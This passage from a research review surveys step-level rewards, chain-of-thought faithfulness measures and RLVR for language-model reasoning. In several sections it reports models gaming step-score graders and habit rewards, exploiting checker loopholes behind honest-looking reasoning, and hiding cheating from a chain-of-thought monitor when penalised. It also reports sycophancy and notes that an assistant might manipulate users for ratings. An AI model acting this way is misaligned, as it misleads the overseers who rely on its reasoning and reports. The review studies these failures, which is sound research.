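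*Step-KTO* (2025) measures step validity directly, which the other experiments do not. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked as good or bad, and Step-KTO adds such marks for each step. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model had at least one faulty step in 27.3% of its right answers on 500 MATH problems, as judged by the reasoning model QwQ. Training with marks on whole answers alone lowered this share to 21.1%, and training with marks on steps as well lowered it to 19.9%. The difference between the two methods is only a handful of solutions, so most of the gain in step validity did not need step judgements. This fits the earlier argument that shared parameters let feedback on answers discourage bad methods.

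Step judgements may matter more when a problem requires finding evidence as well as reasoning from it. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model on questions that take several searches to answer, using a reward model that checks whether each step is logical and supported by evidence. The trained model gave exactly the right answer 2.5 points more often than a method rewarded for answers, and 9.2 points more often on one set of questions that require long chains. These gains are again in answers rather than steps. *PRO-Step* justifies its reward by arguing that scoring steps by the final answer cannot penalise a flawed search that happens to lead to the right answer.

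### When every step scores well but the chain does not hold together

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) measured both accuracy and the soundness of the reasoning chain. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO on GSM8K and varied only the reward. The step reward was the share of a solution's steps whose calculation matched one in a reference solution, with a penalty for chains over 1.5 times the reference's length. This reward used no preferences, so the experiment concerns step rewards in general.

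Accuracy in the table is measured on all 1,319 test questions, but the other columns cover only 45 of them. A chain is valid if it has no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid chains | Deviation from reference length | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
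| Answer only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 steps, 0.1 answer | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |

The model trained on step rewards alone gave the most correct answers but wrote the fewest valid chains. According to the paper's abstract, step rewards led to higher step validity and lengths closer to the reference, but the results table shows the opposite on both points.

On 45 questions, scores of 0.22 and 0.40 correspond to 10 and 18 valid chains, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between 10 and the mixture's 27 is less likely to be chance, but the mixture produced only two more valid chains than the untrained model. Each reward had only one training run, and a mixture with 0.1 on steps and 0.9 on the answer scored 49.3%, lower than either reward alone, which suggests that results may vary a good deal between runs. The last column shows that the model trained to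 maximise the share of matching steps unexpectedly had a smaller share than the untrained model on these questions, and Palandye and colleagues do not explain why. These results are more a reason for caution about step rewards than a measurement of their effect.

The problem could nevertheless arise if two contradictory lines both contain the expected calculation and so earn the full reward. For example, one line might give the filling time with the drain closed as 120 ÷ 10 = 12 minutes, and the next might say that, because water is escaping through the drain, the tank is still not full after 120 ÷ 10 = 12 minutes. GPT-4o, which classified the errors on the 45 questions, often detected contradictions in the chains produced by training on steps alone. Palandye and colleagues describe such reasoning as "locally plausible but globally inconsistent".

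Averaging the step scores makes this worse, because one failed step lowers the average by 0.25 in a chain of four steps but by only 0.08 in a chain of twelve, while the number of pairs of steps that could conflict rises from 6 to 66. If the scores are multiplied instead, as Lightman and colleagues did, one bad step can give the whole chain a low score, but chains with fewer steps are also favoured.

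*StaRPO* (2026) argues that process rewards correct errors within steps but cannot evaluate how the logic of a chain develops. This is true of a reward that compares each calculation with a list, but not of all process rewards. A grader that reads the earlier lines can mark down line 3 of the tank solution for contradicting line 1, and Step-DPO's labels can identify line 3 as the first wrong step for the same reason.

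### Steps without support in a source text

When a question comes with a passage that contains the answer, a grader can check each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) use these checks to train small reasoning models in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, and call a sentence "faithful" if the passage supports it. Their meaning of the word is closer to step validity than to faithfulness as defined earlier.

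Before training on step judgements, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that the passage supported 67% of the time on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its chains were free of unsupported sentences. These errors mattered even when the final answer was right. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on unsupported sentences from chains that had reached the right answer, and the model got 59% of those questions wrong. That figure is inflated because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time.

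The training method, FaithRL, gives the whole chain −1 if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, each sentence gets 1 or −1 depending on whether an automatic checker finds support for it in the passage. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model also writes a new continuation from the point just before it. Training then compares the two continuations, much as Step-DPO compares two next steps.

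On NewsQA, the share of unsupported sentences in chains with right answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the distilled model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Better accuracy alone does not explain the drop, since all these chains end in right answers. Qwen3-32B judged the sentences for these figures, and it was a different model from the checker that supplied the reward. When the distilled model was trained using GRPO with an answer-only reward, its answers became better supported but its chains became less well supported. Some of that decline could come from longer chains, because one unsupported sentence is enough to fail a chain.

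The second continuation seems to have mattered more than the sentence scores. Across five sets of questions, the passages supported 66.2% of the distilled model's answers before training, 67.2% after training without the second continuation, and 79.8% after training with the full method. Nie and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the chains.

A model can satisfy this kind of checker by repeating the passage. Nie and colleagues saw models add sentences that were correct but contributed nothing, and introduced penalties for repetition. A chain of supported sentences can still end in a conclusion that does not follow from them. The experiment is good evidence that judging sentences can reduce one kind of invalid step in small models, but it did not measure contradictions between steps.

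### Grading whole proofs for rigour

A judgement can cover every step without scoring each one separately. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Mathematicians first graded model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A verifier model then learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its grade.

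A verifier rewarded only for its grade could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the flaws it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the grade. Adding this model's assessment to the reward raised the average quality score it gave the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, without changing the verifier's grading accuracy.

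The proof writer's reward was the verifier's grade combined with a score for assessing its own work. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. If $s$ is the verifier's grade, $s'$ is the grade that the writer gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-criticism, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

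A proof-writing model that reports a fatal flaw in its proof and describes it well gets a reward of 0.24, but it gets nothing if it calls the same proof perfect. For a proof graded 0.5, it gets 0.62 if it assesses the proof accurately and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. Only a rigorous proof with an accurate self-assessment gets the full reward of 1, so the model gets a higher reward for finding and fixing an error than for just reporting it.

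The model ran a long search, repeatedly criticising and rewriting its proofs. Using this search, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Mathematicians graded these proofs. When the model failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its attempt.

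A proof that contradicts itself or drops an assumption without saying so should fail this kind of grading, so the results are strong evidence that training on judgements can produce coherent reasoning. They are less informative about how much the rigour reward contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model on answers alone, and the search supplied part of the performance. They also compared their model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, without allowing rewriting, but they used their own verifier for the grading.

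### Labels, grader errors and harder domains

Checking an answer takes a few tokens of information per problem, whereas a human-written solution takes hundreds. People who judge steps also disagree, and Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their step annotations because the annotators were unreliable or the problems were ambiguous. Models can do some of the grading, and in the last two rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2, an automatic procedure replaced the human graders. It generated many critiques of each proof, checked the flaws they reported, and assigned the lowest grade that had enough valid critiques to support it.

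Automatic labels still depend on a capable judge. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions in which the model seems to recall the answer and bypass its own reasoning. It proposes rewarding the reasoning according to a rubric written for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and people filtered them. According to the paper, this limits the method on tasks beyond current models' abilities.

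Models can also learn to exploit a grader's errors, and *ScalePRM* (2025) documents several ways of gaming step scores. When part of the reward was the average step score, models broke simple operations into many tiny correct steps. Under another scheme, they put the whole solution into one step, so that one favourable judgement earned full marks. Some added an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the grader gave full marks to that instead. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that two kinds of step reward rose quickly in training while solutions became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. Tying the step rewards more closely to the final answer prevented this but brought back some dependence on that answer.

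The same problem occurs outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit videos, rewarding both the finished edit and good working habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on it. After a while, the reward for habits kept rising while the reward for the finished edit fell. The agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to an edit. Lowering the weight on habits to zero partway through training reduced the problem, and the agents reflected more often than when the weight stayed fixed.

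Many domains also lack an agreed standard for a good step. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where an engineer can measure a finished layout's power consumption but needs detailed expertise to judge the individual decisions behind it. They also expect feedback on answers to improve reasoning more in mathematics than elsewhere, because a bad step in mathematics usually spoils the answer. The same is not true of an assistant rewarded for satisfied users, since manipulating the users may improve its ratings.

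## Experiments that train models to make their reasoning traceable

A reasoning chain may play no part in producing the answer even if its steps pass the strictest check, as with the flawless tank solution copied from a stray note. In their work on confessions, Ferreira and colleagues included the result of a test for this in a reward. Other researchers have trained models directly on the scores of such tests.

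### Turning an intervention into a preference

Suppose a model writes several chains for the tank problem, all ending in 12. A researcher cuts each chain short and makes the model answer at once. Without the rest of chain A, the probability of "12" falls from 95% to 40%. Without the rest of chain B, it falls only to 93%, so the model needed little of what chain B says. If $\tilde{c}$ is the altered version of chain $c$, the score is

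$$f(c) = p(a \mid x, c) - p(a \mid x, \tilde{c}),$$

which gives 0.55 for A and 0.02 for B. The researcher then enters A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one in the ordinary DPO loss.

Nobody has to read the chains, and the score provides information that a reader could not get from the text. This removes the main obstacle to judging faithfulness. But the score describes the model that wrote the chains, and training changes that model. The trained model may write more chains like A without depending on them as the original model did, so researchers have to repeat the test after training.

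In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this recipe to compare six measures of faithfulness and test whether training on one improves the others.

| Measure | What the researchers do | Sign of a faithful chain |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cut the chain off before the answer | The answer becomes less likely |
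| Filler Token | Replace the chain with meaningless symbols | The answer becomes less likely |
| Adding Mistake | Put an error into one step and let the model write the rest | The answer becomes less likely |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model write the rest | The answer stays as likely |
| CC-SHAP | Estimate how much each word of the question contributes to the chain and to the answer | The contributions match |
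| Unlearning | Train the model to forget the knowledge behind one step at a time | The answer changes |

Sun and colleagues call unlearning a parametric measure because it changes the model's weights, and they call the other five measures contextual. They trained Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (school science) and LogiQA. Each run targeted one measure, using either DPO or plain fine-tuning on the highest-scoring chains. CC-SHAP took too much compute to train on, so they used it only for testing.

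DPO raised the faithfulness scores by 0.020 on average and fine-tuning raised them by 0.013, so showing the model a chain to avoid helped. Both gains are small on scales that run up to 1. Accuracy rose in every OpenBookQA run, by 6.3 points on average with DPO, but barely changed on LogiQA.

Four of the measures alter the chain. Training on one of these four improved another in 96 of 144 cases. If training had no effect on the other measures, about half of the cases would still have shown an improvement by chance. The table shows the DPO results for Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA.

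| Training target | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing (best at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early Answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler Token | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Early Answering and Filler Token models merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

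Training on Adding Mistake doubled the model's score on that measure but slightly lowered its Early Answering score and made it less stable under paraphrase. Across all models and datasets, training on Adding Mistake lowered Paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two measures conflict, because a model does well on Adding Mistake by being sensitive to changes in the chain and on Paraphrasing by ignoring harmless ones. Merging two trained models by adding their weight changes together greatly increased sensitivity but again lowered Paraphrasing scores. A model that reacts to any change in its chain would score well on three of these measures without following its reasoning in any useful sense.

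The unlearning measure looks like a better training target. Training on it improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 cases, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as more reliable. But training on contextual measures improved unlearning scores almost as often, in 40 of 48 cases. The 47 of 55 count also excludes the fine-tuned Llama model on LogiQA, where fine-tuning did much worse than DPO. The unlearning measure's advantage is therefore clearer when the alternative is training on one contextual measure to improve another.

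Some of the gains also concern coherence. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, even though its reasoning was that spas mostly offer beauty treatments and stress relief. After training, it connected the choice to a fact in the prompt about the benefits of rest. Sun and colleagues read the chains that had improved on several contextual measures at once and mostly found better agreement between reasoning and answer. Training seems to have reduced one kind of contradiction even though the preferences did not refer to contradictions, but the evidence for this comes from reading examples.

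Different measures of faithfulness can also rank the same two models differently. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a distilled DeepSeek model. When a planted hint changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of cases and the DeepSeek model in 54%. But hiding the chain from the model shifted the answers less in Qwen3-8B, so by that measure it was the less faithful of the two. A measure based on gradients, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the chain, gave the same ranking as acknowledgment. Jia and colleagues treat acknowledgment as the standard here, but a model can acknowledge using a hint and still make little use of the rest of its chain.

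### Answers that follow an edited structure

Some applications have a model fill in a structure, such as a checklist or rubric, before it decides, so that an expert can correct an entry and get a corrected decision. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works on tasks where a fixed rule determines the decision from the structure. For the tank, the structure might list a volume of 120, an inflow of 10 and an outflow of 0. If someone changes the outflow to 2, the only answer consistent with the new structure is 15 minutes.

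The four real tasks were grading chemistry answers with a rubric, checking claims through yes-or-no questions, checking statements against a table through a query, and predicting a program's output from a trace of its variables. Twelve models often gave answers that agreed with their own structures but did not change when those structures were edited. On three of the tasks, the average score fell by roughly 18 to 23 points when the answer also had to follow the edit.

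For DPO, Somov and colleagues showed the model an edited structure. They used the answer that followed from it as the chosen response and a "stubborn" answer that kept to the original as the rejected one. The last column below is the second result divided by the first, which is the share of initially consistent cases in which the model also followed the edit.

| Model and task | Answer fits the model's own structure | Answers fit both the original and the edited structure | Share of consistent cases that follow the edit |
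|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry grading | 63% → 86% | 52% → 73% | 83% → 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, claims | 72% → 93% | 31% → 29% | 43% → 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, tables | 28% → 33% | 19% → 26% | 68% → 79% |
| Qwen3-8B, programs | 55% → 60% | 30% → 37% | 55% → 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chemistry grading | 35% → 31% | 27% → 29% | 77% → 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, claims | 51% → 50% | 26% → 29% | 51% → 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tables | 20% → 22% | 17% → 18% | 85% → 82% |
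| Llama-3.1-8B, programs | 32% → 41% | 22% → 34% | 69% → 83% |

DPO raised the share in the last column in six of the eight comparisons, which is good evidence that preference training can make answers depend more on written intermediate steps. The largest gain in the middle column, for Qwen3-8B on chemistry grading, is less impressive than it looks because it came almost entirely from the model applying its own rubric more consistently. The share of consistent cases that followed the edit barely changed.

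The clearest failure is Qwen3-8B on claims. After training, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its answers nearly always agreed with its own checklist, but it followed edits to the checklist less often. A model that can judge a claim directly doesn't need the checklist, and its answer can agree with the checklist because both are right. An evaluator who checked only for agreement would have concluded that faithfulness had improved greatly.

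Telling the models to trust the edited structure above all else had small and inconsistent effects. Passing the structure to an external program that computed the decision worked much better, reducing the gap to less than 3 points in most configurations. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty applying the rule. On programs, though, the stronger Qwen models seem to have ignored the trace and worked out the output from the code.

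Training a model to follow a structure such as a checklist is desirable only if the structure is sound, because the model will also follow bad entries. Before DPO, the models followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one.

### Changing the report or changing the computation

When a reasoning chain doesn't match what the model did, the model can either describe its computation more accurately or start to compute in the way it describes. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) could tell these remedies apart because they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. For a question about the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, a probe can indicate whether the model represented Justin Bieber on the way to the answer. They then scored how well the chains agreed with the probes' results.

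Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters had agreement scores between 0.45 and 0.76 (1 is perfect) on two-step factual questions, questions with a misleading hint, and two-digit multiplication. On the factual questions, the usual mismatch was that the reasoning chain named the intermediate person but the probe did not detect that person. The researchers then trained the models for both agreement and accuracy, using DPO, GRPO or fine-tuning on selected responses. The best method for each model and task raised the agreement score by an average of 25.5% of its starting value.

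After training, the model began to compute its multiplication answers from the partial products it wrote down. On the factual and hint questions, its computation changed little, but its written reasoning described that computation better. Gains carried over between the factual and hint questions, but not between either of these and multiplication. The multiplication result is evidence that rewards of this kind can change the model's computation as well as its text. However, no ordinary judge could have supplied this reward, and the average gain combines results from DPO and the other two methods.

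### Chains that other models can carry out

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents REMUL (Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners), a method in which other models continue a model's reasoning. A "speaker" model writes a chain of reasoning and an answer. The researchers cut the chain at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three "listener" models continue from each cut without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker earns one point each time a listener reaches the same answer, whether or not that answer is right, up to nine points per chain.

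This reward measures whether the early part of a chain leads the listeners to the conclusion. It is closer to a measure of legibility than of faithfulness, because the speaker may have reached its answer some other way. The listeners also see the question, so on easy questions they may agree with the speaker without relying on the chain.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems. "Hints admitted" is how often the model cited a hint when the hint changed its answer. The last two columns give summary scores for how much the answers depend on the reasoning chain being complete and on it being free of errors.

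| Training | Accuracy | Hints admitted | Dependence on the full chain | Sensitivity to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Right answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| Admitting hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |

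Rewarding listener agreement made the chains look more faithful on every measure but lowered accuracy, while rewarding right answers had the opposite effect. Adding the two rewards produced a model less accurate than the original and no more faithful. During that run, the agreement reward rose slowly and the correctness reward stagnated. Sivakumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a conflict. It may not be the kind Kaufmann and colleagues describe, in which no high-scoring chain can report the computation. In the paper's formula, a right answer added three points and agreement added up to nine, so the weighting may partly explain why the correctness reward stagnated.

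REMUL first trains the speaker on listener agreement alone, rather than on the combined reward. It then fine-tunes the speaker on correct answers, computing the loss only on the answer's words and not on the reasoning chain. The speaker kept most of its faithfulness gain, and its accuracy ended above its starting point. Results for a Phi-4 model were similar.

Training a model to admit using hints raised admissions by more than 12 points but taught it little else. Its answers depended less on its reasoning chain than they had before training. If faithfulness were measured only by admissions, this model would rank as the most faithful in the table.

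REMUL's chains also received slightly higher legibility ratings from a judging model and contained fewer phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", which usually mark a change of direction. This makes the chains easier to follow but the last column of the table harder to interpret. A model that reconsiders less often will also catch fewer inserted mistakes, so some of the extra sensitivity may come from a loss of self-correction.

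### Chains that predict the output

A chain that reveals where the answer came from should make that answer more predictable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, turned this into a reward by sampling 16 responses to a prompt and comparing how probable an output is after its own chain with how probable it is on average after all 16:

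$$\hat{I} = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c) - \log \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c_k).$$

If an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other 15, the average is 0.15 and the score is $\log 6 \approx 1.8$. If the probability is 0.9 after every chain, the score is 0. A tank problem on which all 16 chains lead to the answer 12 therefore scores 0, even if the model depends on each chain.

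The experiments used tasks with a loophole. In one, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a hard mathematics problem. In another, a program could pass by memorising the two visible tests, and in a third, an empty formal statement could pass as a translation of a theorem. On the mathematics and translation tasks, models rewarded only for passing the check learned to write reasoning that looked honest and then exploit the loophole in their output, even though no one had penalised them for mentioning it.

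OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that penalising unwanted content in a chain can hide it without removing its cause. When Anwar and colleagues added a reward for chains in which a monitoring model detected no cheating, the chains became more misleading on all three tasks. Also adding the information reward kept the monitor accurate on the programming and mathematics tasks. The model stopped cheating on the programming task and never started on the mathematics task. On the translation task, cheating became less common but continued.

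A judging model also rated coverage, or how completely each chain described the steps that led to the output, from 0 to 4. On the programming task, coverage was 0.8 with the task reward alone, 1.7 with the monitor's reward added and 2.6 with the information reward as well. Legibility stayed above 3.9 in every case, so chains that concealed the exploit were as easy to read as chains that described it. On the mathematics task, the monitor's reward by itself raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3 but made the chains more deceptive, so a fluent but misleading chain can apparently also earn a high coverage rating.

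A model could easily increase its information reward by repeating its answer in the chain. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained the larger model GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it about the reward in some runs. They found explicit attempts at gaming in about 1% of responses and concluded that current models do not seem to exploit the reward. But the share of chains that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55% when they told the model in the prompt that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The average score also rose by about a quarter, so a model given a description of its reward may well raise its score by repeating its answer.

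### Rewards that worse chains can earn

Several earlier rewards for faithfulness favoured worse reasoning. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on logic puzzles and number games, rewarding right answers and giving an extra reward when the reasoning chain passed a test of its influence on the answer. Two such tests, Early Answering and the related measure CIR, delete part of the chain and reward a loss of confidence in the answer. Models trained on them wrote chains of about 350 and 316 tokens respectively, compared with 1,890 for a model rewarded only for right answers. Only 27% and 30% of their chains explicitly derived the answer.

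Yu and colleagues attribute this to the deletion measure, which rewards a model when removing part of its reasoning changes the answer. If a chain contains little useful information, the answer is partly a guess, and almost any deletion can change it. Training on Adding Mistake caused a different problem, because a model that never checks its work is easily misled by an inserted error. The share of chains with self-corrections fell from 18% to 12%, and the share of exploratory steps fell from 80% to 31%. Chain length changed little in the DPO experiments of Sun and colleagues, which used some of the same measures. Their models learned from a fixed set of preference pairs, which gives a model less opportunity to discover such shortcuts than continued reinforcement learning does.

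The alternative, CRoS, keeps every step but shuffles the order. If $\ell(c)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after chain $c$, the score is $\ell(c)$ minus the average of $\ell$ over two shuffled versions of $c$. Among chains that reach the right answer to the same question, those with higher scores get a larger reward. The table compares models trained with different extra rewards. "Sufficiency" rewards chains from which another model can derive the answer, much as REMUL does.

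| Extra reward | Accuracy on new tasks | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.0% | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| None (right answers only) | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| Early Answering | 34.2% | 4.8% | 0.154 |
| CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| Adding Mistake | 43.0% | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| Sufficiency | 43.8% | 13.3% | 0.106 |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

CRoS gave the highest accuracy and was the only extra reward that increased acknowledgment of hints. It also produced the most sycophantic model and the lowest refusal rates on two of three tests of whether a model declines questions it cannot answer. If the sycophancy score is the share of answers that give way to a hint, the model followed hints about twice as often as before training. Even with the higher acknowledgment rate, roughly 14% of its answers would then follow a hint without acknowledging it, up from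 about 8%.

Shuffling is also an imperfect test of dependence. "The drain is closed" and "water enters at 10 litres a minute" can swap places without harm, so a model may use both and still score low. The score also comes from a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the reward favours chains whose order affects the old model. Only the later tests can show whether the new model relies on those chains.

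*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found no benefit from a behavioural faithfulness reward. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation among several people and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the correct choice about 13% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point, plus a faithfulness bonus of 0.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. On a measure that weights speaking and silence equally, the untrained reasoning model scored 0.536, a model rewarded only for correct decisions scored 0.520, and the model trained with the bonus scored 0.549. The bonus was meant to make decisions depend more on the reasoning, but that dependence also did not improve.

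One cause was that shortening the reasoning affects the model's decisions regardless of what was removed. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak almost every time. Replacing the missing half with neutral filler of the same length changed more decisions than cutting it. A model can therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a reasoning section rather than on its content. Mendi and Bent isolated the effect of content by comparing the shortened chain with the filler version. They found a modest but reliable effect in the untrained model, but the reward could not target it.

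The training algorithm, GRPO, was another obstacle. If all eight responses to a prompt wrongly choose silence, they all earn 0, none beats the group's average, and the model learns nothing from them. Mendi and Bent tried more varied responses and longer training, which gave an estimated five to ten times as much usable signal, but performance levelled off at the same point. They also repeated the training with three random seeds and found larger differences between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards, so a single run of each could easily have suggested that the faithfulness bonus helped.

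## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers as a comparison

Several of the experiments above used a reward for correct answers alone as their baseline. RLVR trains on that reward, with a program checking the answer and nothing scoring the chain of thought. It uses no preferences, but it shows how reasoning changes when the reward does not depend on it. If chains become sounder or less sound under RLVR, a similar change after RLHF may not be due to the judges' opinion of the reasoning.

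The results apply best to RLHF when the reward model sees only the answer. Both methods then change the probability of the whole response, including the chain, according to a score for the answer alone, so shared parameters and limited sampling should have similar effects. The main difference is that persuasive arguments don't affect a program that checks answers. Under RLVR, a faulty chain is rewarded only if its answer is right, whereas the graders in the RLHF study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues approved many wrong answers that came with persuasive arguments. RLVR therefore probably harms reasoning less than training on a preference for convincing answers would. We can't learn from RLVR how a model's reasoning might change if judges read the chain.

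### Why rewarding answers could favour sound chains

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more likely to answer correctly at the first attempt. Given hundreds of attempts, however, the base model often solves as many problems as the trained one, or more. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already write. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue instead that counting right answers is misleading, because a base model given enough attempts reaches some of them through faulty reasoning.

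Their theoretical argument assumes that sound chains lead to right answers more often than faulty ones do. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a right answer after a sound chain, $\beta$ the probability after a faulty one, and $p$ the share of chains that are sound. The assumption is $\alpha > \beta$. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. In a large group $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$, so the average advantages are

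$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{faulty}] = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

The first is positive and the second negative. Wen, Liu and colleagues conclude that training makes sound chains steadily more common.

In the earlier worked example, 30% of chains were sound and always gave the right answer, while faulty chains gave it one time in seven. The average advantage is then 1.22 for sound chains and −0.52 for faulty ones. But a faulty chain that reaches the right answer also gets 1.22, the same as a sound one. The average for faulty chains is negative only because the other six in seven get −0.82. The theorem therefore predicts that sound chains become more common overall, as they do at the KL-regularised optimum, but it doesn't predict whether their share among right answers changes.

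A positive average advantage does not quite guarantee that sound chains become more common either. Suppose the sound chains are a hundred different derivations, the faulty chains that reach the right answer by luck are all identical, and the wrong answers are spread thinly over many chains. Under the exact gradient that Sinha and colleagues analysed, the lucky chain's probability rises so fast that sound chains at first become rarer.

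The proof applies to any feature that goes with right answers, not only soundness. It would apply to copying from a stray note, if the note was usually right. Wen, Liu and colleagues substitute "long" for "correct" to explain why responses get longer during training. They also accept that $\alpha > \beta$ can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers, and suggest that human feedback may be needed to correct such cases. Preferences would then have a part in making reasoning sound, which the strong form of the claim rules out.

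### Whether sound chains became more common among right answers

The experiments compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, on five sets of mathematics problems. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of $K$ responses has the right answer. The new measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its chain is also accurate and complete. If $D$ of a model's $G$ responses to a question meet both conditions, the estimate is

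$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}.$$

An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged every chain three times. On the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American school competition, the base model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier sets. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

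One AIME problem was about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and placed the crossing point away from the origin, but its answer of 480 was correct.

Under the KL formula, CoT-Pass@K would also rise, but the share of right answers that come from sound chains would stay fixed on each question, so that share is the more direct test. Wen, Liu and colleagues tracked it while reproducing the DAPO training run. The average share rose steadily, both on questions the base model had solved at least once in 64 attempts and on those it had not.

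Sound chains of reasoning slowly became more common among right answers. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained faulty reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of sound chains.

Some of the rise may come from how the chains were judged. An incomplete chain counts as faulty, so a model that learns to write out more of its working will score better without making fewer mistakes. The share is also undefined for a question the model never answers correctly, so the set of hard questions included in the average can change as the model solves more of them.

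Other measurements are less encouraging. *FAPO* (2025), a paper on penalising right answers with flawed reasoning, found that such answers made up 20% to 40% of the correct responses from various models before training. During training, the proportion stayed at around 30% while accuracy rose, as the KL formula predicts. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined problems that a model fails to learn even though it sometimes answers them correctly. The reasoning behind those right answers was poor at the start and did not improve much.

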